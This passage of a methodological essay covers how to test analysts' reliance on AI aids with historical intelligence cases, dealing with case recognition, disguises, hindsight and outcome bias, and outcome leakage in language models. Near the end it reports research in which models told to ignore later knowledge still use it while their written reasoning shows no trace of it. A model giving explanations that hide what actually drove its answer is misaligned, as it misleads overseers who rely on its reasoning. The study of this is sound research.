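The researchers' ratings can't be treated as ground truth. They had discarded any item whose direction they disagreed about, so the remaining evidence was unusually clear. Even then, as they acknowledge, participants disagreed with their ratings, and someone who stuck with ramming may have responded sensibly to the evidence as they saw it. A score based on the ratings would have the same weakness as the experts' answer key in the Khan Shaykhun experiment.

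An unsettled case can still test one narrower kind of reliance. The aid could summarize the file and get some of it wrong, such as by attributing one expert's conclusion to another. Participants could find the error by checking the file, whatever caused the explosion. An experimenter could count how many participants repeat the error. That would measure whether people check an aid's summary against documents they have, but not how they handle the harder task of judging a conclusion.

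### What the Iowa participants may have remembered

The file named the ship and Hartwig. The accident had happened only 15 years earlier and had been in the news for months. In the last questionnaire, participants said how much they had known about it. Cheikes and colleagues compared former analysts' answers with everyone else's and found no difference on average. They do not report how much anyone knew, or whether people who knew more judged the evidence differently.

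This gap matters even though nobody could remember the right answer. A participant might have remembered the Navy's accusation, or that Congress had attacked it. Either memory would affect both how many points the participant gave to sabotage and how they rated the next round's evidence for it, so the points and ratings would be correlated even if the points didn't influence the ratings. The results are consistent with this. Across the three comparisons between one round's points and the next round's ratings, the correlations were 0.59, 0.44 and 0.58 for sabotage, and ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 for the other two theories. The correlations could also be higher for sabotage because evidence about a man's state of mind leaves more room for interpretation than evidence about gunpowder. A table of results split by prior knowledge would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

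Some participants could also have known the case from training. The explosion is the main exercise for practicing ACH in Morgan Jones's handbook *The Thinker's Toolkit*, and the researchers took part of their evidence from that book. Like the Cuban crisis, the explosion is a good teaching case, so instructors use it in courses and analysts come across it there.

### How recognition changes the score

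Recognition does more damage when the outcome is known, because it can supply the answer. Suppose the aid's advice is wrong and 70 participants start with the right answer. Thirty of them have recognized the case and know how it ended, so they ignore the aid. The other 40 are judging the evidence, and half of them switch to the aid's answer.

| | Started right, received wrong advice | Held firm | Relative self-reliance |
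|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the case | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Did not recognize it | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 71% |

The experimenter would report that people resisted bad advice 71% of the time, even though participants who didn't recognize the case did so only half the time. The other ratio, relative AI reliance, would hardly change, because it counts only people who start out wrong, which excludes anyone who remembers the outcome correctly. Recognition therefore tends to hide over-reliance but not under-reliance, and a reader of the results could conclude that analysts are too reluctant to accept the AI's advice when they actually accept it too readily.

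Recognition also makes differences between groups look smaller. If a warning label on the aid raises the true rate among the 40 from 50% to 60%, four more people hold firm, and the overall figure rises from 71% to 77%. The measured improvement is about six percentage points instead of ten, and a small experiment would probably fail to detect it.

If one group recognizes the case more often than another, it can seem better at resisting bad advice even when it isn't. Suppose the 70 participants above are working analysts, and the experimenter compares them with members of the public. Forty members of the public start with the right answer without recognizing the case, and half of them hold firm, the same share as among analysts who didn't recognize it. Only five others recognize the case, and all five hold firm. The public's score is 25 out of 45, or 56%, against 71% for the analysts. This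 would look like evidence that professional experience protects people from bad advice, but the experience only helped the analysts remember the case.

Participants can also recognize a case late. The aid's advice may reveal which case it is, particularly if the advice is correct and names the detail most people remember. Suppose 20 participants start with the wrong answer about Cuba, then read the aid's argument that the Soviets are bringing in medium-range missiles. Eight find the argument convincing and change their answers. Four others change theirs because they now recognize the case. Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although a third of the switches had nothing to do with trusting the aid.

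Participants who recognize a case may still remember the wrong answer. Many people remember that the search of Iraq found no banned weapons, but fewer will remember that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range. A participant who recognizes Iraq and concludes that every alarming claim was false will reject correct advice about the missiles, which would look like under-reliance. Because the effect of recognition depends on whether people know the answer to the particular question, an experimenter can ask about parts of a famous case that few people remember.

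### Telling people to ignore what they know

The simplest approach is to leave the case undisguised and ask participants to set the outcome aside. *Weighing the Evidence* (Davies and Gustafson, 2017) describes a class exercise on Iraq at Brunel University in London that does this. Students receive information about the six main sources that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had on Iraq's weapons. Their instructors tell them to ignore postwar findings and concentrate on what was available in late 2002.

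The students first count the sources, and four of the six support the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Then they examine the sources and find that one is mostly a courier for another, who has links to opposition groups, and that a third was repeating what people in his circle said. They also tend to find a new source, still on trial, "dodgy". When they grade the sources for reliability and add up the grades, the total usually favors the conclusion that Iraq had no such weapons. When they repeat the exercise with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) software, they usually reach the same answer, but sometimes the opposite one.

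Davies and Gustafson consider the known answer an advantage. They also think that working through the evidence limits hindsight bias, and they see the occasional conclusion that there were weapons as a reminder that the 2002 assessment was far from unreasonable. This makes sense for teaching history, because students are supposed to find out how hard the problem was, and that surprises them only if they know how it ended.

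The exercise is hard to interpret as evidence about judgment. The students know which sources turned out to be bad, and the summary on which their handout is based mentions that the service later withdrew two of them. Their suspicion of those sources may therefore come from careful reading or from memory. Some groups still conclude that Iraq had weapons, which suggests that knowing the outcome doesn't dictate the result. But finding out how much that knowledge contributes would require a comparison with students who had never heard of the case, and for Iraq such students are hard to find. A test of reliance with the same instruction would face the same doubt about every participant who rejected wrong advice.

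### Carter Racing and the limits of a good disguise

A disguise can change much more than names. "Carter Racing", a well-known business school exercise, turns the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 into a decision about a car race. The shuttle broke apart because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. In the exercise, a racing team's engine has been blowing gaskets, the day of the race is cold, and its members disagree about whether temperature contributes to the failures.

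*Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) retells the story with new names. The team's owners have an hour to decide whether to withdraw from the race. They get back half of their $15,000 entry fee if they withdraw, and may win a sponsorship worth $1 million a year if they finish in the top five. The money stands in for the pressure on the shuttle program to keep to its schedule. Players who are focused on sponsorship are unlikely to think of a space shuttle.

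The new setting also changes the stakes. Seven astronauts died on Challenger, whereas the racing team mostly risks an engine and its finances. A manager could reasonably accept a 20% chance of a blown gasket but not of losing a crew, so a player who chooses to race has not necessarily repeated the mistake of launching. A reliance test should have participants predict whether the gasket will fail, because the answer does not depend on the stakes.

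Even the answer to that question comes from the real case, because the race never took place. Since the shuttle's seals failed, the experimenter declares that the gasket would have failed too. This is fair only if the file preserves everything that linked cold to failure, which is harder to guarantee the more a disguise changes. A case that disguises a country stays closer to the original, since the evidence still describes the same weapons or troop movements under different names.

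Disguises also become less effective over time. In a public message board post called *Carter Racing Exercise?*, someone looking for a copy of the exercise explained that its facts mirror the Challenger launch, which players learn afterward. Anyone who searches for the exercise by name can find this out before playing. The same would happen to a disguised Cuba or Iraq case once researchers published it, so each new experiment may need a new disguise, and participants should not have internet access while they work.

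A disguise can also leave traces that affect people who never identify the case. Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981). Political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic one, and recommended what the United States should do. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials holding their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another contained reminders of Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. These details were irrelevant to the right policy, but students who read the first version favored stronger intervention, even though they did not rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War than the other students did.

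Gilovich's students apparently responded to the reminders without noticing the resemblance. In a disguised Cuba file, a bearded revolutionary leader and an island close to a superpower might make the threat of nuclear missiles seem more plausible to someone who never thinks "this is Cuba". That person would truthfully deny recognizing anything. As one precaution, the experimenter can first show the file to a separate group of people similar to the participants and ask what it reminds them of. If several mention the same event, the experimenter can remove the details that prompted them and try again with new people.

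### Obscure cases

Choosing a little-known case avoids much of this work, because the evidence can stay as it was and participants can use whatever they know about the region. But what makes a case famous usually also leads to good records. Cuba, the Yom Kippur War and Iraq all led to investigations that produced the timelines and source histories a case file needs. For a minor episode, an experimenter may find only a few released reports and no firm account of what was true.

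How obscure a case is also depends on the participants. A specialist on a country may have studied an incident during training that 95% of the public has never heard of. If the test compares specialists with other analysts, the specialists will recognize more of the cases, and the comparison will have the same flaw as the one above between analysts and the public. The experimenter could give specialists cases from outside their region, but would then be testing them as generalists.

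### Asking participants, then deciding whom to count

However well the case is disguised, the experimenter should ask participants whether they recognized it, ideally after they give a final answer and before anyone reveals the outcome. Asking earlier encourages them to guess which event they are reading about. If the question comes after the outcome, some will feel that they knew all along. Participants should name the event, say when it occurred to them and say how they think it ended. A yes or no isn't enough, because someone who mistook Cuba for another crisis, or who recognized it only after giving a final answer, did not get the answer from memory.

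Some participants will still not admit that they recognized the case, perhaps because they think doing so was cheating. In the example with 70 participants, suppose only 20 of the 30 who recognized it admit it. Excluding those 20 leaves 50 people, of whom 30 held firm. The measured rate falls from 71% to 60%, which is closer to 50% but still too high.

Excluding participants who recognize a case also creates problems. They are likely to be better informed than the others, and they might have resisted bad advice more often even on a case they had never seen. The 50% describes only the participants who remain. And if the right advice leads more people to recognize the case than the wrong advice does, exclusions will remove more people from one group than the other, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. For this reason, recognition before the advice is easier to handle than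 recognition caused by it. An experimenter could ask participants to note anything familiar when they give their first answer, but that might prompt them to guess which case it is, so it would be worth trying on only part of the sample.

Separately reporting the results of participants who recognize the case is better than discarding them. Readers can then see the overall figure, the figure without those who named the right event, and the figure without anyone who expressed a suspicion. If all three are close, recognition probably didn't matter much. If they are, say, 71%, 60% and 50%, the experiment has not measured reliance precisely, and its authors should say so. Separate reporting also shows whether any participants knew how the case ended and still followed the aid to the wrong answer, which would be extreme over-reliance.

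All this takes more participants. If 30 of every 70 recognize the case, an experimenter who wants 50 usable people in each group must recruit nearly 90 per group. Whitesmith's and MITRE's experiments together had roughly 60 participants.

### What a disguise takes away from an expert

A specialist on Iraq in 2002 knew Saddam Hussein's record and how his government worked. If the experimenter changes the country's name, the specialist can't apply this knowledge. The experimenter can restore the history in a few paragraphs of background, but must then choose which parts matter. A specialist might have remembered something the experimenter thought irrelevant and used it to notice a mistake by the AI aid.

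Disguising a case can also make technical knowledge useless. An experimenter might change the size of the aluminum tubes so that participants don't recognize Iraq. The rocket's dimensions would have to change to match, which is easy. But the number of centrifuges Iraq would have needed also depended on the size of the tubes, and an engineer who checked the calculation would find that it no longer worked. Replacing the tubes with other equipment would mean inventing a new technical dispute. The experimenter may do better to leave the tubes out and accept fewer questions.

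Experts who can't use their own knowledge are less able to challenge the aid, so a disguised test could make them look more dependent on it than they would be at their desks. But what experts know can also mislead them, as the belief in Soviet caution did in 1962 and the Israeli conception did in 1973. A case file can describe such a belief, but participants who have just read about it will give it up more readily than people who had worked with it for years. If the aid correctly contradicts the belief, the disguised test will make experts look more willing to accept correct advice than they are.

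An experimenter could give participants some expertise without making the case recognizable. Half of them might spend a day studying the invented country, including its past crises and its leaders' habits, before opening the file. The other half would see only the standard background. Comparing the two groups would show whether knowing a country helps people spot an aid's mistakes or makes them dismiss its good advice. A day of study gives much less expertise than a career does, but the experimenter would know exactly what each participant had learned.

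## How knowing the outcome distorts the material and the scoring

The participants may not know how a historical case ended, but whoever builds the case file does, and the people who grade the answers may too. Psychologists have spent fifty years studying how knowing the outcome changes judgment, and much of their work began with a little-known war.

### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the first paper, describes the original experiments, which date from 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and gave the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage concerned a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to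 war on the plains.

Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups, usually of about 20. One group read only the passage. The other four each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three groups were told something false. Everyone then judged how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who learned no outcome | Average from students who read that this outcome happened |
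|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six tests of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

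Some of that rise could be sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After drawing two red and two blue balls, the chance of blue seems to be 50%. If the next ball is blue, it is reasonable to think the chance was a little higher than 50%. Similarly, a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested.

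This excuse does not apply to Fischhoff's second experiment, in which 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers for that outcome still rose by an average of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for it.

The Gurkha war is a poor example of people failing to ignore a known outcome, though writers often use it to illustrate these effects. Students who were told that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, gave a British victory a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who had read no outcome. Across the war's four possible endings, being told an ending raised its estimated probability by only about one percentage point on average. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except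 chance, and the study's overall result depends on the other three events.

### How large the bias is

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, with mixed results. In 2021 researchers repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60, somewhat above medium. Two other teams, in 2024 and 2025, failed to reproduce the bias. The 2021 researchers also repeated, with 608 people, a related experiment from 1977 and found an effect size of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

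Reviews suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to an effect of about 0.35. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.39 is a shift of about eight points. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac trivia questions, so eight points may be a little high for a case file.

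An eight-point shift will change a yes-or-no answer only for someone already close to 50%. But a designer who knows the outcome makes dozens of small decisions about what to include, and the same bias can affect each of them.

### Analysts, readers and overseers

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published for government use, applied these findings to three groups who judge intelligence after the fact: the analysts who wrote it, the officials who read it and the overseers who investigate when it fails.

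Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment is the relevant one for analysts. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, 119 people gave probabilities for 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. When they tried to recall their answers three to six months later, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The distortion was weaker when people recalled their answers after two weeks.

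Heuer's evidence about readers of intelligence reports comes from experiments in which about 320 people answered 75 almanac questions. Some then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without the answers. On 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another, they claimed more confidence in the correct answer than they could plausibly have had. Heuer concludes that officials underrate how much they learn from intelligence reports. The conclusion is reasonable, but almanac questions produce an unusually large bias.

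Heuer's evidence on overseers is Fischhoff's 1975 work, but he overstates the result. Learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, whereas Heuer writes that it roughly doubles the perceived probability. With four possible outcomes, the average starting probability is 25%, and a rise of 10.8 points takes it to about 36%.

The participants in all these experiments were students. Heuer tried to repeat the memory test with several analysts who had made numerical forecasts on two subjects. Few analysts qualified because CIA estimates rarely contained numbers, and the results were "not clear-cut" but leaned the same way. Heuer adds that experts, including intelligence analysts, behaved like students in similar psychological tests. He also suspects that the bias is stronger in people whose careers depend on their judgment, but there is little direct evidence for this.

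### What participants think they would have thought

Reliance experiments already protect against false memories of participants' first answers by recording those answers at the time. Suppose a participant moves from 30% to 50%, halfway to the aid's 70%. If the experimenter had not recorded the 30% and instead asked for it after revealing that the event happened, the participant might remember starting at 45%. They would then seem to have moved only a fifth of the way to the aid's estimate (5 of 25 points), and so to have relied on the aid much less than they did.

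The experimenter also needs to ask participants how useful the aid was before revealing the outcome. Like Heuer's readers, participants who learned from an aid that was right may feel that they would have reached the answer anyway, and those who followed one that was wrong may remember having had doubts.

In some exercises, such as the Brunel University class on Iraq's weapons, everyone knows the outcome. A common remedy for hindsight bias is to have people consider how events could have turned out differently. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues write that several researchers have neutralized the bias this way. In the dissertation *I knew it all along* (2018), von der Beck explains that thinking about alternatives reminds people how uncertain things were beforehand.

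The broader evidence is less encouraging. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find less of it than other studies. One reason may be that considering alternative outcomes helps only if people can easily think of them. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of the bias varies with how easily the known outcome and the alternatives come to mind. Someone who struggles to imagine Khrushchev keeping the missiles at home may decide that the deployment was inevitable. Asking participants for one or two alternatives would therefore probably work better than asking for a long list.

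Instructions to judge in foresight have also worked at least once, contrary to Fischhoff's result. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who had already judged in hindsight lowered their probabilities when they were then told to judge in foresight. Two weeks later, their answers depended on which kind of judgment they had given last. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that simple warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might help.

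None of these remedies is reliable enough for a test in which participants know the outcome. They are more useful in the discussion afterward, when participants want to know whether they should have foreseen it.

### Ten reports trimmed to four

A designer can distort a case without changing any document. In an invented example, an archive holds ten reports from the week before one country attacked another, and an analyst who has read none of them puts the chance of an attack at 20%.

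| Report | How likely the report is if an attack is coming, compared with if it is not | Does a designer who knows about the attack keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks move toward the border | Twice as likely | Yes |
| The army calls up its reserve doctors | Twice as likely | Yes |
| An agent warns of war within days | Twice as likely | Yes |
| Foreign advisers send their families home | Twice as likely | Yes |
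| Soldiers get leave for the harvest | Half as likely | No |
| The president agrees to go abroad next week | Half as likely | No |
| The air force grounds planes for repairs | Half as likely | No |
| A minister resigns over a housing scandal | Equally likely | No |
| A port raises its fees | Equally likely | No |
| A newspaper changes owners | Equally likely | No |

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the reports are independent, the four warnings multiply the odds by 16 and the three reassuring reports divide them by 8. Someone who reasons correctly from all ten reports will end with odds of 2 to 4, or 33%, while someone who reasons just as correctly from only the four warnings will end with odds of 16 to 4, or 80%.

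If there had been no attack, a designer might have kept the three reassuring reports and the one about the port, and the right answer from that file would be about 3%. Most designers would be more careful, but keeping three warnings and one reassuring report "for balance" would still raise the right answer from 33% to 50%.

Trimming the file also changes what the test measures. With all ten reports, most careful participants would wrongly start with "no", so their responses to correct advice would count toward relative AI reliance. With only the four warnings, most would start with "yes", and their responses to wrong advice would count toward relative self-reliance. That advice would be easy to reject because every document they had would contradict it. The experimenter might then report that analysts resist an aid's mistakes, when analysts with a normal mixture of reports might not.

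Removing only the three irrelevant reports would leave the right answer at 33%, but it would still make the task easier. Participants would no longer have to work out which reports mattered, and the aid could no longer mislead them by giving weight to a trivial one. Analysts use AI largely to search and summarize, so this could remove one of the errors most worth testing. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that afterward "a signal is always crystal clear", and removing the irrelevant reports would make the signal clearer to participants before they know the outcome.

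### Choosing evidence without knowing the ending

Fischhoff's students showed how such trimming could happen without intent to mislead. They rated the relevance of each part of the Gurkha passage from one to seven. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among those who believed the British had won, 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had, and 4.3 among those who had read no outcome. A designer with room for only half the passage would probably keep that line if the British had won and might well cut it if the Gurkhas had.

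People who write about real events seem to make similar choices. Von der Beck describes a comparison of Wikipedia articles from before and after events, which found hindsight bias in articles on disasters. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view and reliable sources, but an author can follow both rules and still look only for sources that explain what happened. A case file on an intelligence failure is at similar risk, because its designer also starts from something that went badly wrong.

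Designers usually learn a case from later histories, and Von Der Beck, Nestler and colleagues note in *What drives increases in hindsight impressions* that reading a biased account can increase the reader's own hindsight bias. Recollections carry a similar risk. In the essay that Bruce reprints, Jack Davis quotes a supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts explaining the 1973 failure a decade later. The supervisor said the analysts had held off until they saw one sign, then until they saw another, and that the war had begun by the time they saw the last one. That may be accurate, but hindsight also tends to produce accounts in which an orderly series of signs leads to war. The experimenter should build the file from documents written before the cut-off and use memoirs only to find those documents.

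In *Debiasing media articles*, Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021) come closest to testing a remedy that designers could use. They had 164 people write an article about a dam from several newspaper reports, and told some of them that the dam had collapsed. Ten coders who did not know the writers' conditions rated how strongly each article hinted at disaster. Guidance on avoiding hindsight bias reduced the hints when writers received it before they began, but made no difference when they received it afterward and used it to revise.

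A designer who assembles the file first and checks it for bias later is relying on the version that failed. Having someone who does not know the ending choose the evidence would be safer still, because it removes the cause of the bias instead of asking people to overcome it. Nestler and colleagues did not test this, and suitable people would be hard to find for Cuba or Iraq. One solution is to disguise the documents before anyone selects from them. Another, borrowed from Fischhoff, is to tell two selectors opposite endings and include everything that either of them chooses. That would have kept eight of the ten reports in the example above, and the experimenter could add the other two as noise.

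Random selection avoids relying on the selectors' judgment and keeps irrelevant reports in their original proportion. But real archives contain so much noise that a random sample can easily miss the relevant reports. In the Cuban case, only eight reports might have related to the missiles, against more than a thousand from observers. Even if all eight had arrived before the cut-off, a random sample of 50 from a thousand would contain none of them about two times in three. The experimenter could include a few of the eight on purpose, draw the rest at random and tell participants roughly how many reports the file represents, so that they know they face less noise than the original analysts did.

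These methods also depend on where the documents come from. Much of the accessible evidence on all three historical cases comes from investigators who already knew the outcome and were looking for what analysts had missed. Even if someone selects blindly from a post-mortem's list, the selection will still reflect what those investigators were looking for. Where the records allow it, the experimenter should start from everything that reached the analysts in a given week.

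### Scoring the same reasoning after success and failure

Hindsight bias changes how probable people think an outcome was. Outcome bias makes them judge a decision by its result even when they know the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated outcome bias with 20 students who rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

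A successful outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points across all seven pairs of cases. This probably understates the bias, since each student rated both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The outcome's effect on ratings was between 0.77 and 1.1, about two or three times the average for hindsight bias. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success, with an effect of 0.64, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Baron and Hershey had answers from only eight students on this question.

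Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that if a doctor knew things about a patient that the evaluator does not, a bad result is some evidence that the doctor ignored a warning. A commission that lacks some of what analysts knew could make the same argument. But scorers in an experiment can read the whole case file, so they learn nothing more from the outcome about how well a participant used it.

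Outcome bias can affect scores when someone grades the participants' reasoning, but it cannot affect a yes-or-no answer that the experimenter marks against a known fact. Suppose two participants accept an AI aid's advice after checking its two main claims against the file, and the advice is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A scorer who knows this may call the first participant careful and the second gullible, and the experiment would then appear to show that careless people over-rely on AI.

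Fixing the scoring key in advance prevents the experimenter from adjusting it to fit the results, but it does not remove hindsight, because the person who writes the key already knows how the case ended. A key for the Gurkha war might give a point for noticing that the British officers had learned caution, but if the Gurkhas had won, it might give the point for noticing the mountains instead. The experimenter could have one person write a key as if the event had happened and another as if it hadn't, then keep only the points that appear in both. The key should also list the specific steps that earn credit. Telling scorers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, because people who already believed they should ignore it were still biased.

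If an experimenter takes the scoring key from an official inquiry, a question Heuer suggests for overseers can help: if the opposite outcome had occurred, would it have been predictable from the same information? Heuer cites no experiment that tests the question, but it can help separate criticisms that hold under either outcome from those that depend on hindsight. Analysts should have compared Iraq's aluminum tubes with the Nasser rocket even if the tubes had turned out to be for centrifuges, so a key can reward that comparison. But if no missiles had reached Cuba, few people would have criticized the estimators for giving too little weight to the Soviet crews, so a key that rewards participants for stressing the crews may only be rewarding them for being right.

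The most direct remedy is to hide from scorers how the case ended and whether the aid's advice was correct, so the disguise has to work on them as well as on the participants. Baron and Hershey's results support this remedy but do not test it. A reliance experiment could test it with little extra work by giving the same written answers to three groups of scorers and telling one that the attack happened, another that it did not, and the third nothing about the outcome. If the three groups gave similar grades, the scoring key would be specific enough to withstand outcome bias. If they didn't, the experimenter should use only the third group's grades and report how far the other groups' grades differed from them.

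## GPT and two disguised wars: when the aid may know the ending

It is much harder to find a capable AI model that has never encountered the Cuban missile crisis than to find scorers who do not know how a case ended. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including histories, memoirs and the reports of inquiries. Outcome leakage occurs when a model uses that knowledge to advise on a historical case, so that its advice depends partly on how the case ended and not only on the evidence in the file.

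### Pearl Harbor, Yom Kippur and an invented missile

In 2023 Itai Brun and Tehilla Shwartz-Altshuler had GPT play a national intelligence analyst, in what they called the first empirical study of GPT in an intelligence setting. Brun once headed analysis in Israeli military intelligence, and Shwartz-Altshuler is a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute. They ran three series of about ten simulations, one each on Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War, and an invented missile launch from Syria at Israel in 2014.

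The researchers left out the names of the countries and organizations and described an imaginary world instead. They gave GPT raw intelligence in stages and asked what it meant. They varied the runs to see how GPT handled irrelevant reports, whether it was familiar with the events and whether it gave stock answers.

From evidence from the eve of the 1973 war, GPT judged that war was becoming more likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, though it did not predict war the next day. Its conclusions were close to what the Agranat Commission thought the army's chief of staff should have advised. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler rated GPT's work as comparable to that of an analyst with several years of experience. They were most impressed that it pointed out contradictions between the evidence and an expert's view. People attached to a "conception" tend to explain such contradictions away.

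GPT may have reasoned well, but it may also have recognized the war. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler tested for familiarity, but they do not say in their article how they tested or what they found, and they seem to have published no fuller account. The invented incident had no ending for GPT to have learned, so it could have served as a check, but they do not report its results separately.

The choice of evidence could also explain the alarm. *Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Israeli think tank INSS in 2020, anticipated that AI could give assessments "immune to typical human bias" unless people introduced bias through the data they chose to enter. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler knew how both real cases ended when they prepared the data. GPT lowered its estimate when reassuring reports came in, even when an expert in the simulation was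 alarmed, so it did not treat everything as a warning. But both historical cases ended in a surprise attack. A disguised file from a time when Sadat threatened war without attacking would have shown whether GPT could distinguish such a case from one that ended in an attack.

GPT could have benefited from hindsight without recognizing the case. For fifty years, people writing about the 1973 war have warned analysts not to cling to an assumption, and a model trained on this writing may look for contradictions in any file about massing armies. This general hindsight would not spoil a test of reliance, because the aids analysts use today have it too, but knowing how the particular case ended would, because no aid can know that about a live question.

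The simulations did not test reliance, since nobody had to decide whether to accept GPT's advice. They are also weak evidence about current AI, which has improved greatly since 2023. Later work with historical files has had other aims. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen used software to search declassified State Department cables from the 1970s for unusual messages and for points where the content changed. They wanted to know whether these were more common before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan than in earlier, more successful periods.

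### Telling a model to forget

The simplest precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after the cut-off date, much as instructors at Brunel University tell students to ignore what investigators later found in Iraq. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this precaution in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and telling them to use only what people knew before January 1, 2023.

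Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which it has learned nothing new. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The answers to the other 276 became known after the latest cutoff. A model that could set aside what it had learned would do about equally well on both sets.

The researchers scored each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 67% and 51%, respectively. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, which puts the models' score on the older questions at about 0.17, still better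 than on the newer ones and equivalent to giving the right answer 59%.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage makes an event harder for a model to ignore. If so, Cuba would be an especially difficult case, since people have been writing about the crisis for more than sixty years.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the leakage. The researchers asked for step-by-step explanations, and an automated audit found that more than 98% of them contained nothing from after the date in the instruction. Human reviewers checked a sample of 36 and agreed with the audit 94% of the time. The models still did better on the older questions.

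Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, one model answered 100% and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should have had no information about. Other leaks can't be identified from the explanation. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024, another model suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, so the low figure could reflect good judgment or knowledge of the outcome, and the explanation fits both. An experimenter who checks an aid's advice for anachronisms would catch only the first kind of leak.

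The three models trained for reasoning had the cleanest explanations but the largest gaps. When the models answered directly, the gap was 0.086 for these three and 0.064 for the other six. Li and colleagues think this training may teach models to build respectable arguments for answers they already have. But with so few models, from several companies, the difference could also be due to the reasoning models having learned more facts.

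The older questions do not seem to have been much easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, counting only predictions from each question's first two weeks. A more direct check used questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136, better than GPT-5.1's 0.204, even though it did slightly worse on questions that were new to both. This is strong evidence that the models were using what they had learned in training.

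The leak could be much larger or smaller in a case file, because Li and colleagues neither disguised the questions nor supplied evidence to reason from. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on studying the human mind with AI limited to historical text, notes that instructions to forget are especially unreliable when later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model asked about Soviet caution as if it were 1962 might draw on what historians later learned about Khrushchev without mentioning missiles. Researchers are still trying to improve these instructions, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes prompts based on recall.

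### Hiding the case from a model

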